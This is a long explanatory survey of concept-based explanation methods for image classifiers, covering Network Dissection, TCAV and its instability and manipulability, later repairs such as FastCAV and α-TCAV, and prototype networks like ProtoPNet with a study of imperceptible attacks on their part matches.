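# Concept-based explanation of deep neural networks: prototypes, concept summaries and interactive tools

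## What a concept-level explanation claims

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to help people understand the behaviour of machine-learning systems. Its methods describe what happens inside a neural network in terms of properties that people can recognise in its inputs, such as "wheel", "stripes" or "dog face". Much of the work concerns image classifiers, and most of it dates from 2017 or later.

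The word "concept" has no settled definition. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from 2017 to mid-2023 and found four kinds: attributes that people define, clusters of similar samples, training examples or parts of them, and fragments of text descriptions. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a function that gives every input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also includes concepts that people have no word for. But in an explanation, people must be able to recognise a concept, and it must correspond to something inside the network. Nothing guarantees that a concept meets both requirements, and the main worry about these methods is that their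 concepts may describe what people easily recognise instead of what the network uses to make its predictions.

### Layers, units and activations

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of hidden units, or neurons, and each unit outputs a number called its activation. In InceptionV1, a much-studied image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, a unit computes a weighted sum of activations from the previous layer and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and the weights between them. They found units in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation, and a unit in a later layer that responds to dog heads from any angle.

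Image classifiers usually apply each unit at every position in a grid, with the same weights everywhere. Such a unit is called a channel (in image models, "neuron" and "channel" mean the same thing), and its outputs form an activation map, which shows roughly where in the image the channel responds. A layer with 500 channels on a 14-by-14 grid produces 500 maps of 196 numbers each. Averaging each map gives 500 activations, which serve as the layer's activation vector for that image. The vector is a point in the layer's activation space, which has 500 axes.

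Many concept methods begin by splitting the network in two at some layer. The early part, h, turns an input x into activations, and the later part, g, turns those activations into a prediction, so the whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)). A researcher can then alter the activations, run only g and see how the prediction changes. The choice of layer affects which concepts can be found. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) point out in *CRAFT*, which presents a method for extracting concepts from image classifiers, that a classifier gradually merges images of the same class on the way to the output. Concepts that are separate at an earlier layer can therefore be blended at a later one.

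### From heat maps to concepts

The older way to explain an image classifier is a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency or attribution map. The simplest version colours each pixel by how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

Some of these maps depend little on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at every step. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, kept producing the same picture however much of the network was random. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test, so the result counts only against particular methods, although *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025)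 notes that the methods that passed tend to give noisy maps.

Even a heat map that passes shows only where the important pixels are. Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a standard classifier, ResNet50, labels "shovel". The heat map marks a region of the picture but doesn't explain the mistake. Their concept-level explanation identifies "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear when shoveling snow. These names are human interpretations of what the method extracted, but they suggest how the error could arise.

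In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured how much heat maps help people predict a classifier's output. In their online study, 1,150 participants looked at images and the classifier's predictions, then guessed its output on new images without heat maps. Some participants had also seen heat maps during training. For a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, participants trained with GradCAM maps guessed correctly 84.1% of the time in the last session, compared with 62.9% for those given no explanations. Heat maps also helped with a leaf classifier, but none of the six heat-map methods helped with a classifier that often confused kit foxes and red foxes.

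Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps fall short because they show where the important features are but not what they are. If a heat map highlights the ears of both foxes, it does not show which ear shape matters. Across the three tasks, heat maps helped less where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, a correlation that supports this explanation but does not prove it. Concepts have not solved the problem so far, since the method of Fel and colleagues failed on the same foxes.

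A heat map also covers only one image. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, calls such explanations local and contrasts them with global ones, which hold for many inputs. Concept explanations can be either. "This picture scored high for parrot because of the beak" explains one prediction, while "beaks raise the parrot score" describes a class, and a person could check it against thousands of pictures. A method may also attach a concept to a hidden unit ("this channel responds to beaks") without linking it to predictions.

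Methods also differ in when they introduce concepts. A post hoc method describes a trained network without changing it, while a built-in method designs the network so that its predictions pass through concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, one layer has a unit for each concept on a list, and everything after that layer uses only those units. This design guarantees that the predicted concepts influence the output. However, Barez and colleagues note that accuracy often suffers when the list omits something the task needs, and that variants which recover the accuracy do so by also letting uninterpretable information through. Poeta and colleagues reserve the word "prototype" for built-in methods, whereas Fel and colleagues also apply it to clusters extracted from a network after training.

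### Readable, used, understood

"This layer represents stripes" can mean that someone can tell from the layer's activations whether stripes are present, that the network uses this information in its predictions, or that people who look at what the method displays agree that it shows stripes. Papers often shift between these meanings, but each needs its own evidence.

Researchers usually test whether a property is readable by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts the property. High accuracy shows only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on pairs of past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task, and then probed for tense. In one design,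 the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%.

Much of the tense information came from ready-made word vectors, the lists of numbers representing words at the network's input. When a network of the same design learned from ordinary data but started with random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from about 82% to 61%. These networks were small by later standards, but one case is enough to show that a network can encode a property it does not need.

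Showing that a network uses a concept requires an intervention. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, recommends intervening to find out which properties the original model relies on. Barez and colleagues treat concept methods as correlational until someone alters the concept inside the network and observes the effect. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues hold that a pattern of activity represents something if people can reliably decode that thing from it and if changing the pattern alters the system's behaviour in the expected way.

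Understanding is a fact about people, and it can vary independently of the other two. Faithfulness here means how accurately an explanation describes what the network does, and understandability means how easily and consistently people can say what it shows. Colin and colleagues describe two extremes. A full list of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful but nobody can follow it, whereas a drastic simplification is easy to follow but may mislead. People can sometimes learn to understand an unfamiliar concept. Olah and colleagues were puzzled by units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, until they saw that this pattern is a good cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. Fel and colleagues are less concerned about unfamiliar concepts than about people assuming that the model uses a concept because it makes sense to them.

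### A network with two units

Suppose a layer has two units, the first tracking wheels and the second tracking sky, and a photograph produces activations of (3, 4). The later part of the network computes a "car" score as 2 × first + 0 × second, which gives 6. Both properties can be read from the activations and are easy to understand. Ranking them by activation would put sky first, but setting the sky unit to zero leaves the score at 6, while setting the wheel unit to zero reduces it to 0.

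| Activations given to the later part | Distance from (3, 4) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 0 | 6 |
| (3, 0), sky deleted | 4 | 6 |
| (0, 4), wheel deleted | 3 | 0 |

A network always uses a concept for some particular output. If the later part also computed a "landscape" score from the second unit, the network would be using sky for that score, though still not for the car score. An explanation of a single image can also differ from an explanation of the class. On another photograph, with activations (0, 4), the wheel unit contributes nothing, even though wheels raise the car score for the class as a whole.

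Many concept methods summarise a layer by keeping a few concepts and rebuilding the activations from them. **Reconstruction error**, a standard measure of these summaries, is the distance between the rebuilt activations and the real ones. In the same example, a summary that keeps only sky is better by this measure than one that keeps only wheels, because the first rebuilds (0, 4), which is 3 away from the real activations, and the second rebuilds (3, 0), which is 4 away.

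Feeding the rebuilt activations to the later part of the network gives a surrogate model, a copy of the network that uses only the concepts at that layer. The wheel surrogate still scores 6, and the sky surrogate scores 0. Kůr and colleagues call the gap between the original and surrogate outputs the fidelity error. They prove that, if the later part is suitably smooth, this error is at most the reconstruction error times a constant. Here the bound is 2 × 3 = 6, which equals the sky surrogate's fidelity error.

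**Agreement** is the share of all test inputs on which the surrogate and the original network give the same final answer. If the network answers "car" whenever the score is above 1, the wheel surrogate matches the original on this photograph and the sky surrogate does not. The measure is coarse, since a surrogate score of 2 in place of 6 would still count as a match.

**Deletion** and **insertion** test a ranking of concepts by importance. A deletion test starts from the full activations and removes concepts in ranked order, so a good ranking makes the score fall early. The score runs 6, 0, 0 with wheels ranked first and 6, 6, 0 with sky first. An insertion test starts from nothing and adds concepts in the same order, so a good ranking makes the score rise early. The score then runs 0, 6, 6 with wheels first and 0, 0, 6 with sky first. Setting a removed concept to zero is only a convention,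 and researchers disagree about how much it affects the results. None of these measures involves human judgement, so they don't show whether people understand the concepts.

Trained networks show a related mismatch between the size of a pattern in the activations and its use by the network. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It output both correctly on new inputs, computing each as a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer. In that layer, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for around 5%. Analyzing the largest patterns reveals clear groups for the easy property and almost nothing for the hard one.

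*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported the experiments, distinguishes a property's computational role, meaning its contribution to the output once the network has computed it, from how much of the activation pattern the property explains. The example from those experiments used artificial data, which made the roles exactly comparable, though Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and in transformers, the design behind current language models. Unlike the two-unit example, where the larger activation was useless, this one has a faint signal that accounts for half of what the network computes, and a method that keeps only large patterns would discard it.

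### Units with several meanings

Real units often lack the single meaning assumed so far. InceptionV1 contains a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite the neuron as much as possible contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues considered whether some subtle shared feature might explain this and concluded that none does. Such units are called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition, requiring that interventions on the unit affect behaviour connected with each of the concepts.

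Labelling a network one unit at a time works poorly when units are polysemantic. A high activation in 4e:55 is weak evidence of a cat. Deleting the neuron is a poor test of whether the network uses cat faces, because this removes a car signal too. Connections are also harder to trace. Olah and colleagues observe that a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 links that can't be considered separately. They attribute such units to superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons.

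If that is right, it is more natural to label a combination of units. A concept direction is a direction in activation space, given by a set of weights on a layer's units, that stands for one concept. Suppose that a cat face sets units 1 and 2 to 1 and leaves unit 3 at zero, while a car front sets units 1 and 3 to 1 and leaves unit 2 at zero. Unit 1 has the same value for both, but unit 2 minus unit 3 distinguishes them because it equals 1 for the cat and −1 for the car. Finding such a direction in a real layer, with hundreds of units, requires either labelled examples of the concept or a way to extract it from the activations alone.

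## Concepts that people supply, from 2017

The most direct way to attach concepts to a trained network is to list them, collect images that show each one, and look for something inside the network that responds to those images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for single channels. They merged several labelled image collections into one, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels, so a "wheel" label covers only the wheel.

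### Matching channels to labelled regions

Network Dissection scores each channel by how well its activation map outlines each concept. It runs every Broden image through the network and sets each channel's threshold so that only 0.5% of its activations, across all images and positions, exceed it. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the labels and marks the area above the threshold. The overlap score, or intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both the marked and labelled areas divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts added up over the images. If a channel's marked areas cover 1,000 pixels, the labelled wheels cover 1,500 and the two share 500, the score is 500/2,000, or 0.25.

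A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and it takes the label with the highest score. This cut-off is lenient, since two areas of equal size can reach it while sharing less than 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

They also asked raters to look at the image patches that most strongly activated each channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and judge whether the label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attributed to a shortage of suitable low-level concepts in Broden. The check excluded channels whose meaning people had not agreed on, about a quarter of the last convolutional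 layer. A fixed list also has no label for a channel that responds to something not on it, a limit that later methods with open vocabularies try to remove.

A label on a single channel would mean little if almost any direction in activation space matched some concept. To test this, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "channel" was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The number of different concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%, so single channels are unusually good places to look for concepts. But if the later part of the network undoes the rotation, the network's predictions stay exactly the same, so the number of labelled channels can fall sharply without any change in what the network does. The labelling procedure shows what someone can read from a channel, but it doesn't test how the rest of the network uses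 that channel.

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) moved from single channels to combinations. They kept Broden and the thresholds, but learned one weight per channel for each concept, so that the weighted sum of all the thresholded maps outlined the concept as well as possible. In AlexNet, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few examples or very small objects. Individual channels also contributed to several concepts. One in the fifth layer, for example, responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

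The weights for a concept form a concept direction. Fong and Vedaldi compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite ways. "Grass" minus "green" plus "blue" was closest to "sky", though the similarity was only 0.17. Like the labels of Network Dissection, these directions do not by themselves show how a concept affects the network's predictions.

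### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, linked concepts to a network's predictions. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), works on networks that are already trained and does not need images with outlined regions. Anyone can define a concept by collecting pictures of it, and in one experiment 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

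Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" score. The user collects pictures of stripes and a second set of random pictures, runs both through the early part of the network, h, and records the activations at one layer. (TCAV normally keeps the activation of every channel at every position, not one average per channel.) The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The **concept activation vector**, v, is perpendicular to that boundary and points toward the side with the stripes.

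The next step uses pictures of zebras. For each one, TCAV computes the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations, a list of how fast the score would rise as each activation increased. Multiplying the gradient and the concept vector entry by entry and adding up the results gives

S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v,

where gₖ is the later part of the network with class k as its output. S(x) is the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move a tiny step along the concept vector. The **TCAV score** is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

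With a layer of two units, the concept vector (0.6, 0.8) and three zebra pictures, the calculation looks like this:

| Gradient of the zebra score | Product with (0.6, 0.8) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | yes |
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | no |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2 | yes |

Two of the three products are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. Only the signs of the products affect the score, so if the first gradient were (100, 0), its product would be 60 but the score would still be 2/3. A concept that slightly raises the class score of every image gets the maximum of 1, while one that strongly raises it for half the images and lowers it for the rest gets 0.5. A higher TCAV score therefore means a more consistent influence, not necessarily a stronger one. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take the sizes of the products into account.

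TCAV describes the effect of a small step from an image's current activations, whether or not the image contains stripes. Unlike a deletion test, it does not show what would happen if the stripes were removed.

A linear classifier will produce a vector from any two sets of images, even two random ones. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5 on average. A common variant compares the concept's scores with those of "random concepts", vectors trained to separate one random set from another. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. Passing the test shows that a vector's influence is consistent, but cannot show that the vector represents the concept in its label.

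Kim and colleagues also built a case where they knew roughly what the network was using. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in all four. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable, and the score grew with it. When 50 people looked at heat maps from two of these networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

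This is good evidence that TCAV can track what a network uses, although a caption and a photograph are much easier to tell apart than most pairs of concepts. On ordinary classifiers, some results were expected, such as "red" for fire engines, and others suggested bias, such as "female" for aprons. Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade scored fairly high for grade 1, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. TCAV became widely used, and the later tools ACE and ConceptExplainer reuse its scores for concepts they find automatically.

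### Different pictures, different explanations

Both methods depend on the images that define the concepts, often called the probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) changed these images while keeping the network fixed. The network classified scenes into 365 types, and the two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, were both parts of Broden.

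Of the 123 neurons labelled with Network Dissection, 60 received very different labels with the ADE20k and Pascal datasets. One was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. These neurons usually had an overlap score below 0.04 for the other dataset's label, which suggests that most of them were not polysemantic.

TCAV did no better. For 32 concepts, the vectors from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles, even though both sets of vectors could recognise their concepts fairly well. In a layer with many dimensions, many directions can separate the same two groups of pictures, and the one a classifier learns depends on what else differs between the groups. For example, dogs appeared in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's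 training data, but few datasets have concept labels, so there is often little choice.

They also questioned whether the network could plausibly be using the concepts in these explanations to make its predictions. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network can recognise beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms. But when they trained linear classifiers on a standard network's activations, Broden concepts were typically much harder to learn than scenes. Median precision, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. These results don't refute the explanations, because a network may still make some use of a feature it detects poorly, but they suggest that some explanations include concepts that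 merely occur together with the class.

The same work tested how many concepts people can handle. Its 125 online participants marked which concepts were in a picture and then guessed which of four classes the network had predicted. They saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example images for each class.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
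|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, whereas existing methods drew on hundreds. That limit comes mostly from people's preferences. When offered between 4 and 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Recognition had already dropped at 16 concepts, while correct guesses barely changed. The last row may be more awkward for concept methods, since people given ten pictures and no concepts did almost as well in less time.

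### Layers, neighbours and positions

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined what a trained concept vector represents. They generated simple pictures of coloured, textured shapes so that they could choose exactly which concepts defined each class.

A TCAV score applies to one layer, and scores from different layers can conflict. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the network encoded shapes well in both. In ResNet50, stripes appeared to raise the "tiger" score in a late layer but to make no difference in earlier ones. Nicolson and colleagues prove that vectors in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly once per step along the concept vector. Real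 networks are unlikely to meet that condition.

Agreement between layers averaged 0.84 for the artificial pictures and 0.87 for ResNet50, on a scale where 1 means that all layers fall on the same side of the random baseline and 0 means an even split. Only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively, scored 0. Most conclusions would therefore hold if a different layer were tested, but someone who tests a single layer can't tell which ones.

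Concept vectors also mix related concepts. In one version of the artificial data, only triangles could be red, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike. "Red" then received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it was using red. This accuracy shows only that the network did not need red, as redness might still have added a little to a score that was already high enough. Their explanation that the "red" vector partly pointed at triangles fits the similarity between the vectors, but the TCAV score alone can't show whether this happened or the network used red. Some mixing is unavoidable because each shape had one colour, so the "red" vector also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

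The vector can also encode position by accident, because it has separate entries for each place in the image. If the example pictures all have stripes on the left, the vector represents "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues deliberately trained left and right versions to test whether a network treated the same pattern differently in different places.

In their most worrying example, they trained a network to detect melanoma and built vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. The linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison set was random pictures, and 60–75% accurate when it was pictures of lesions that lacked the feature. Guessing gives 50%. The TCAV scores still looked sensible in both cases. Many agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect.

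However, in the more accurate set, the most similar vectors were often those for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood-vessel structures. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the opposite concepts shared a comparison set, and they concluded that neither set of scores was meaningful. Anyone who had looked only at the scores would have believed that the network reasoned like a dermatologist. The researchers recommend testing several layers, checking that related and opposite concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping which parts of the image contribute to the vector.

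### Chance and manipulation

TCAV can give a different score when it is run again with the same concept pictures, layer and network, because it draws a new random comparison set each time. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) analysed this variation mathematically in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* and found that averaging the score over s runs makes its variance proportional to 1/s.

The problem is worst for concepts that the network does not use. In the two-unit network described earlier, the gradient of the "car" score is (2, 0) for every picture and the sky direction is (0, 1), so their dot product is 0. But if the random pictures tilt the estimated vector slightly, to (0.1, 0.995), the dot product becomes 0.2 for every picture and the TCAV score is 1. A tilt the other way gives −0.2 and a TCAV score of 0. A concept with no influence can therefore appear to have a perfectly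 consistent influence, either positive or negative. Averaging many runs would bring the TCAV score to about 0.5, but a concept that raises the "car" score for half the images and lowers it for the other half would also score 0.5.

People can also change the scores deliberately. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that subtly altering the concept pictures can make stripes seem irrelevant to zebras, or corgis important for honeycombs. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) also shows that the scores can be manipulated, and stresses how much they depend on the fairly arbitrary choice of comparison images. Manipulation would matter most in an audit where the company under review supplied the pictures.

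### Repairs

Several later methods change only one part of TCAV. FastCAV, from 2025, computes the vector without training a classifier. It takes the average activations of the concept pictures and subtracts the average over all the pictures, concept and comparison together. If the concept pictures average (3, 1) and an equal number of comparison pictures average (1, 1), the overall average is (2, 1) and the vector is (1, 0).

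Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) prove in *α-TCAV* that this vector always points the same way as the difference between the two groups' averages, here (2, 0). Since TCAV counts only signs, the two vectors give identical scores. FastCAV therefore makes vectors simpler to compute, but they still depend on which pictures are used.

*GCAV* (2025) addresses the disagreement between layers by building one global vector for a concept across layers. It also reports some resistance to manipulation. In a test attack that inflated the importance of "dotted" for zebras, the average score across layers rose by 62% with ordinary TCAV and by 43% with the global vector. A single vector gives more uniform scores, but if layers represent different aspects of a concept, as Nicolson and colleagues suspect, it also removes some information about the network.

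α-TCAV changes the scoring rule. Schnoor and colleagues point out that collecting more pictures makes the vector more stable but does not help the score of a neutral concept, because the products keep falling on either side of zero, however close to it they are. They replace the yes-or-no vote of each image with a gradual one, Φ(α S(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The number α sets how steep the curve is. A very large α brings back ordinary TCAV, and an α close to 0 gives every image a vote of about 0.5.

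They recommend choosing α separately for each image, according to how much that image's product typically varies with the choice of pictures. If the standard deviation of this variation is 0.2 in the sky example, the products 0.2 and −0.2 are one standard deviation from zero, and the votes become 0.84 and 0.16 instead of 1 and 0. If the variation is normally distributed and there is no prior expectation either way, such a vote is the probability that the concept's true influence on that image is positive.

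A flatter curve reproduces the average result of splitting the pictures into batches, training a vector on each and averaging the scores. With five batches, the votes in the example would be 0.69 and 0.31. This version needs only one vector, trained on all the pictures, and for a concept with no influence its variance is about a third lower than the batch method's. The steeper, calibrated version is still quite unstable for such a concept, and its vote on a single image is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

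Schnoor and colleagues tested both versions on bird photographs, using ten attributes and ten species. The flatter version varied least of the four methods compared, and ordinary TCAV varied most. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the main benefit is showing how uncertain each score is.

The bird tests also exposed a problem separate from the scoring rule. Schnoor and colleagues built one reference vector by comparing all birds that had an attribute with all that lacked it, and another by making the comparison within each species. The two could give considerably different results. If an attribute is common in only a few species, the first kind of vector may partly represent those species, and a smoother vote cannot correct that.

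## Prototypes built into the network, from 2017

Researchers fit concept vectors to an already trained network, and many of the potential problems with these vectors come from that extra step. Some researchers concluded that the explanation should be part of the network from the start. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) argued that it may be easy to produce several conflicting explanations of one decision after the fact, all convincing and none correct. They also criticised generating images that excite a unit as much as possible. These images tend to be grey, so researchers add constraints to make them look more natural, and the result then partly reflects the constraints.

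The alternative of building prototypes into the network draws on case-based reasoning, which decides a new case by comparing it with stored ones. If a network classifies a handwritten digit by its distance to a few stored examples, those distances are part of the calculation, so explaining the result doesn't require a second model.

### Whole images as prototypes

In the network of Li and colleagues, an encoder compresses a 784-pixel image of a digit into 40 numbers, and a decoder turns 40 numbers back into a picture. Together they form an autoencoder. A prototype layer stores 15 prototypes, each a list of 40 numbers, and computes the squared distance from the encoded image to each prototype. The last layer computes a score for each digit by multiplying these distances by learned weights and adding the results. Since a large distance is evidence against a class, the weights that matter most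 are negative. One prototype that looks like an 8 has a weight of −20.45 for the class "8", so an image far from it gets a much lower score for that class.

Without further constraints, a prototype could be any point in the activation space and look like nothing at all when decoded. Training therefore minimises a weighted sum of four terms. One penalises wrong classifications, and another penalises differences between each image and the decoder's version of it. The other two concern the prototypes p₁, …, pₘ and the encoded training images h(x₁), …, h(xₙ):

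R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − h(xᵢ)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖h(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖²

R₁ is small when every prototype lies close to some training image, and R₂ is small when every training image lies close to some prototype. Li and colleagues tested both terms on the task of identifying the viewing angle of cars in computer-generated pictures. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. Without R₂, some prototypes resembled each other and the set no longer covered the data well.

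The design was only slightly less accurate than an ordinary convolutional network on these easy tasks, reaching 99.22% against 99.23% on the digits and 93.5% against 94.2% on the cars. But a prototype's appearance could mislead people about how the network used it. One of the 15 digit prototypes looked like a 2, yet its weights for "7" and "8" were more negative than its weight for "2". Li and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because the shape resembles a 7 if its tail is hidden and an 8 if two of its ends are joined.

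### This looks like that

Decoders of this kind failed to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, dropped the decoder and compared parts of images instead of whole ones. They developed their network, ProtoPNet, mainly on photographs of 200 bird species, and most later work followed its design.

ProtoPNet's convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid with an activation vector at each of the 49 positions. Each vector corresponds roughly to a patch of the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length, and each species has ten, which makes 2,000 in all. The network measures the distance d from a prototype to every patch and converts it into a similarity score,

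s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero. Only the best-matching patch counts for each prototype. The last layer multiplies the 2,000 resulting scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

Training has three stages:

1. The convolutional layers and the prototypes learn together, while the last layer stays fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others. One extra cost pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of the right species, and another pushes patches away from prototypes of the wrong species.
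2. Each prototype moves to the nearest patch from a training image of its own species. This step, called projection, is what makes it possible to show the prototype as a piece of a real photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that it does not change a correct, confident prediction, provided that the prototypes move only a little and a few other conditions hold.
3. The last layer learns its weights, with a penalty that drives the negative ones towards zero. Otherwise the network could rely heavily on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

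A small case with two species, one prototype each and two patches shows the calculation. Suppose the prototype for the clay-coloured sparrow is (1, 0), the prototype for Brewer's sparrow is (0, 1), and ε is small enough to ignore.

| Patch | d² to clay-coloured | Similarity | d² to Brewer's | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.05 | log 21 = 3.04 | 1.45 | 0.52 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | log 3 = 1.10 | 0.50 | log 3 = 1.10 |

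The best matches score 3.04 and 1.10. With weights of 1 for a prototype's own species and 0 for the other, these are also the class scores. The usual conversion to probabilities gives 21/(21 + 3), or 87.5%, for the clay-coloured sparrow. Setting the first similarity to zero would reverse the prediction, so the network certainly uses this prototype.

In one example, ProtoPNet matched a red-bellied woodpecker's head to a prototype head with a score of 6.499, and its wing to a prototype wing with a score of 4.392. Its accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranged from 3.5 points below an ordinary network's to 2.9 points above, depending on the convolutional layers. Combining three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy but also multiplied the number of prototypes.

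Chen and colleagues contrasted their prototypes with those one could find by searching for the input that most activates a unit in a trained network. Prototypes found this way take no part in the network's computation, so explanations based on them may not be faithful. The same objection applies to later methods that extract prototypes from an already trained network.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype networks, lists three reasons why researchers regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The arithmetic above confirms the first two. It cannot confirm the third, because the convolutional layers determine which patches end up close together, and these layers are as hard to understand as those of any other network.

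### Likeness to the network and likeness to people

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network treats two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested both directions of this condition on the bird photographs.

In one experiment, researchers took a photograph in which ProtoPNet had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. They then searched for a change to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, that would move the match elsewhere. In their best-known example, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than before, and still identified the species correctly.

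They tested this attack on 200 correctly classified photographs for each of two networks, targeting the five prototypes most similar to each photograph. They counted the attack as successful if at least one prototype then matched a different place better than its original one. It succeeded on 99.5% of photographs for the first network and 93.0% for the second. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these figures to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs dropped from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

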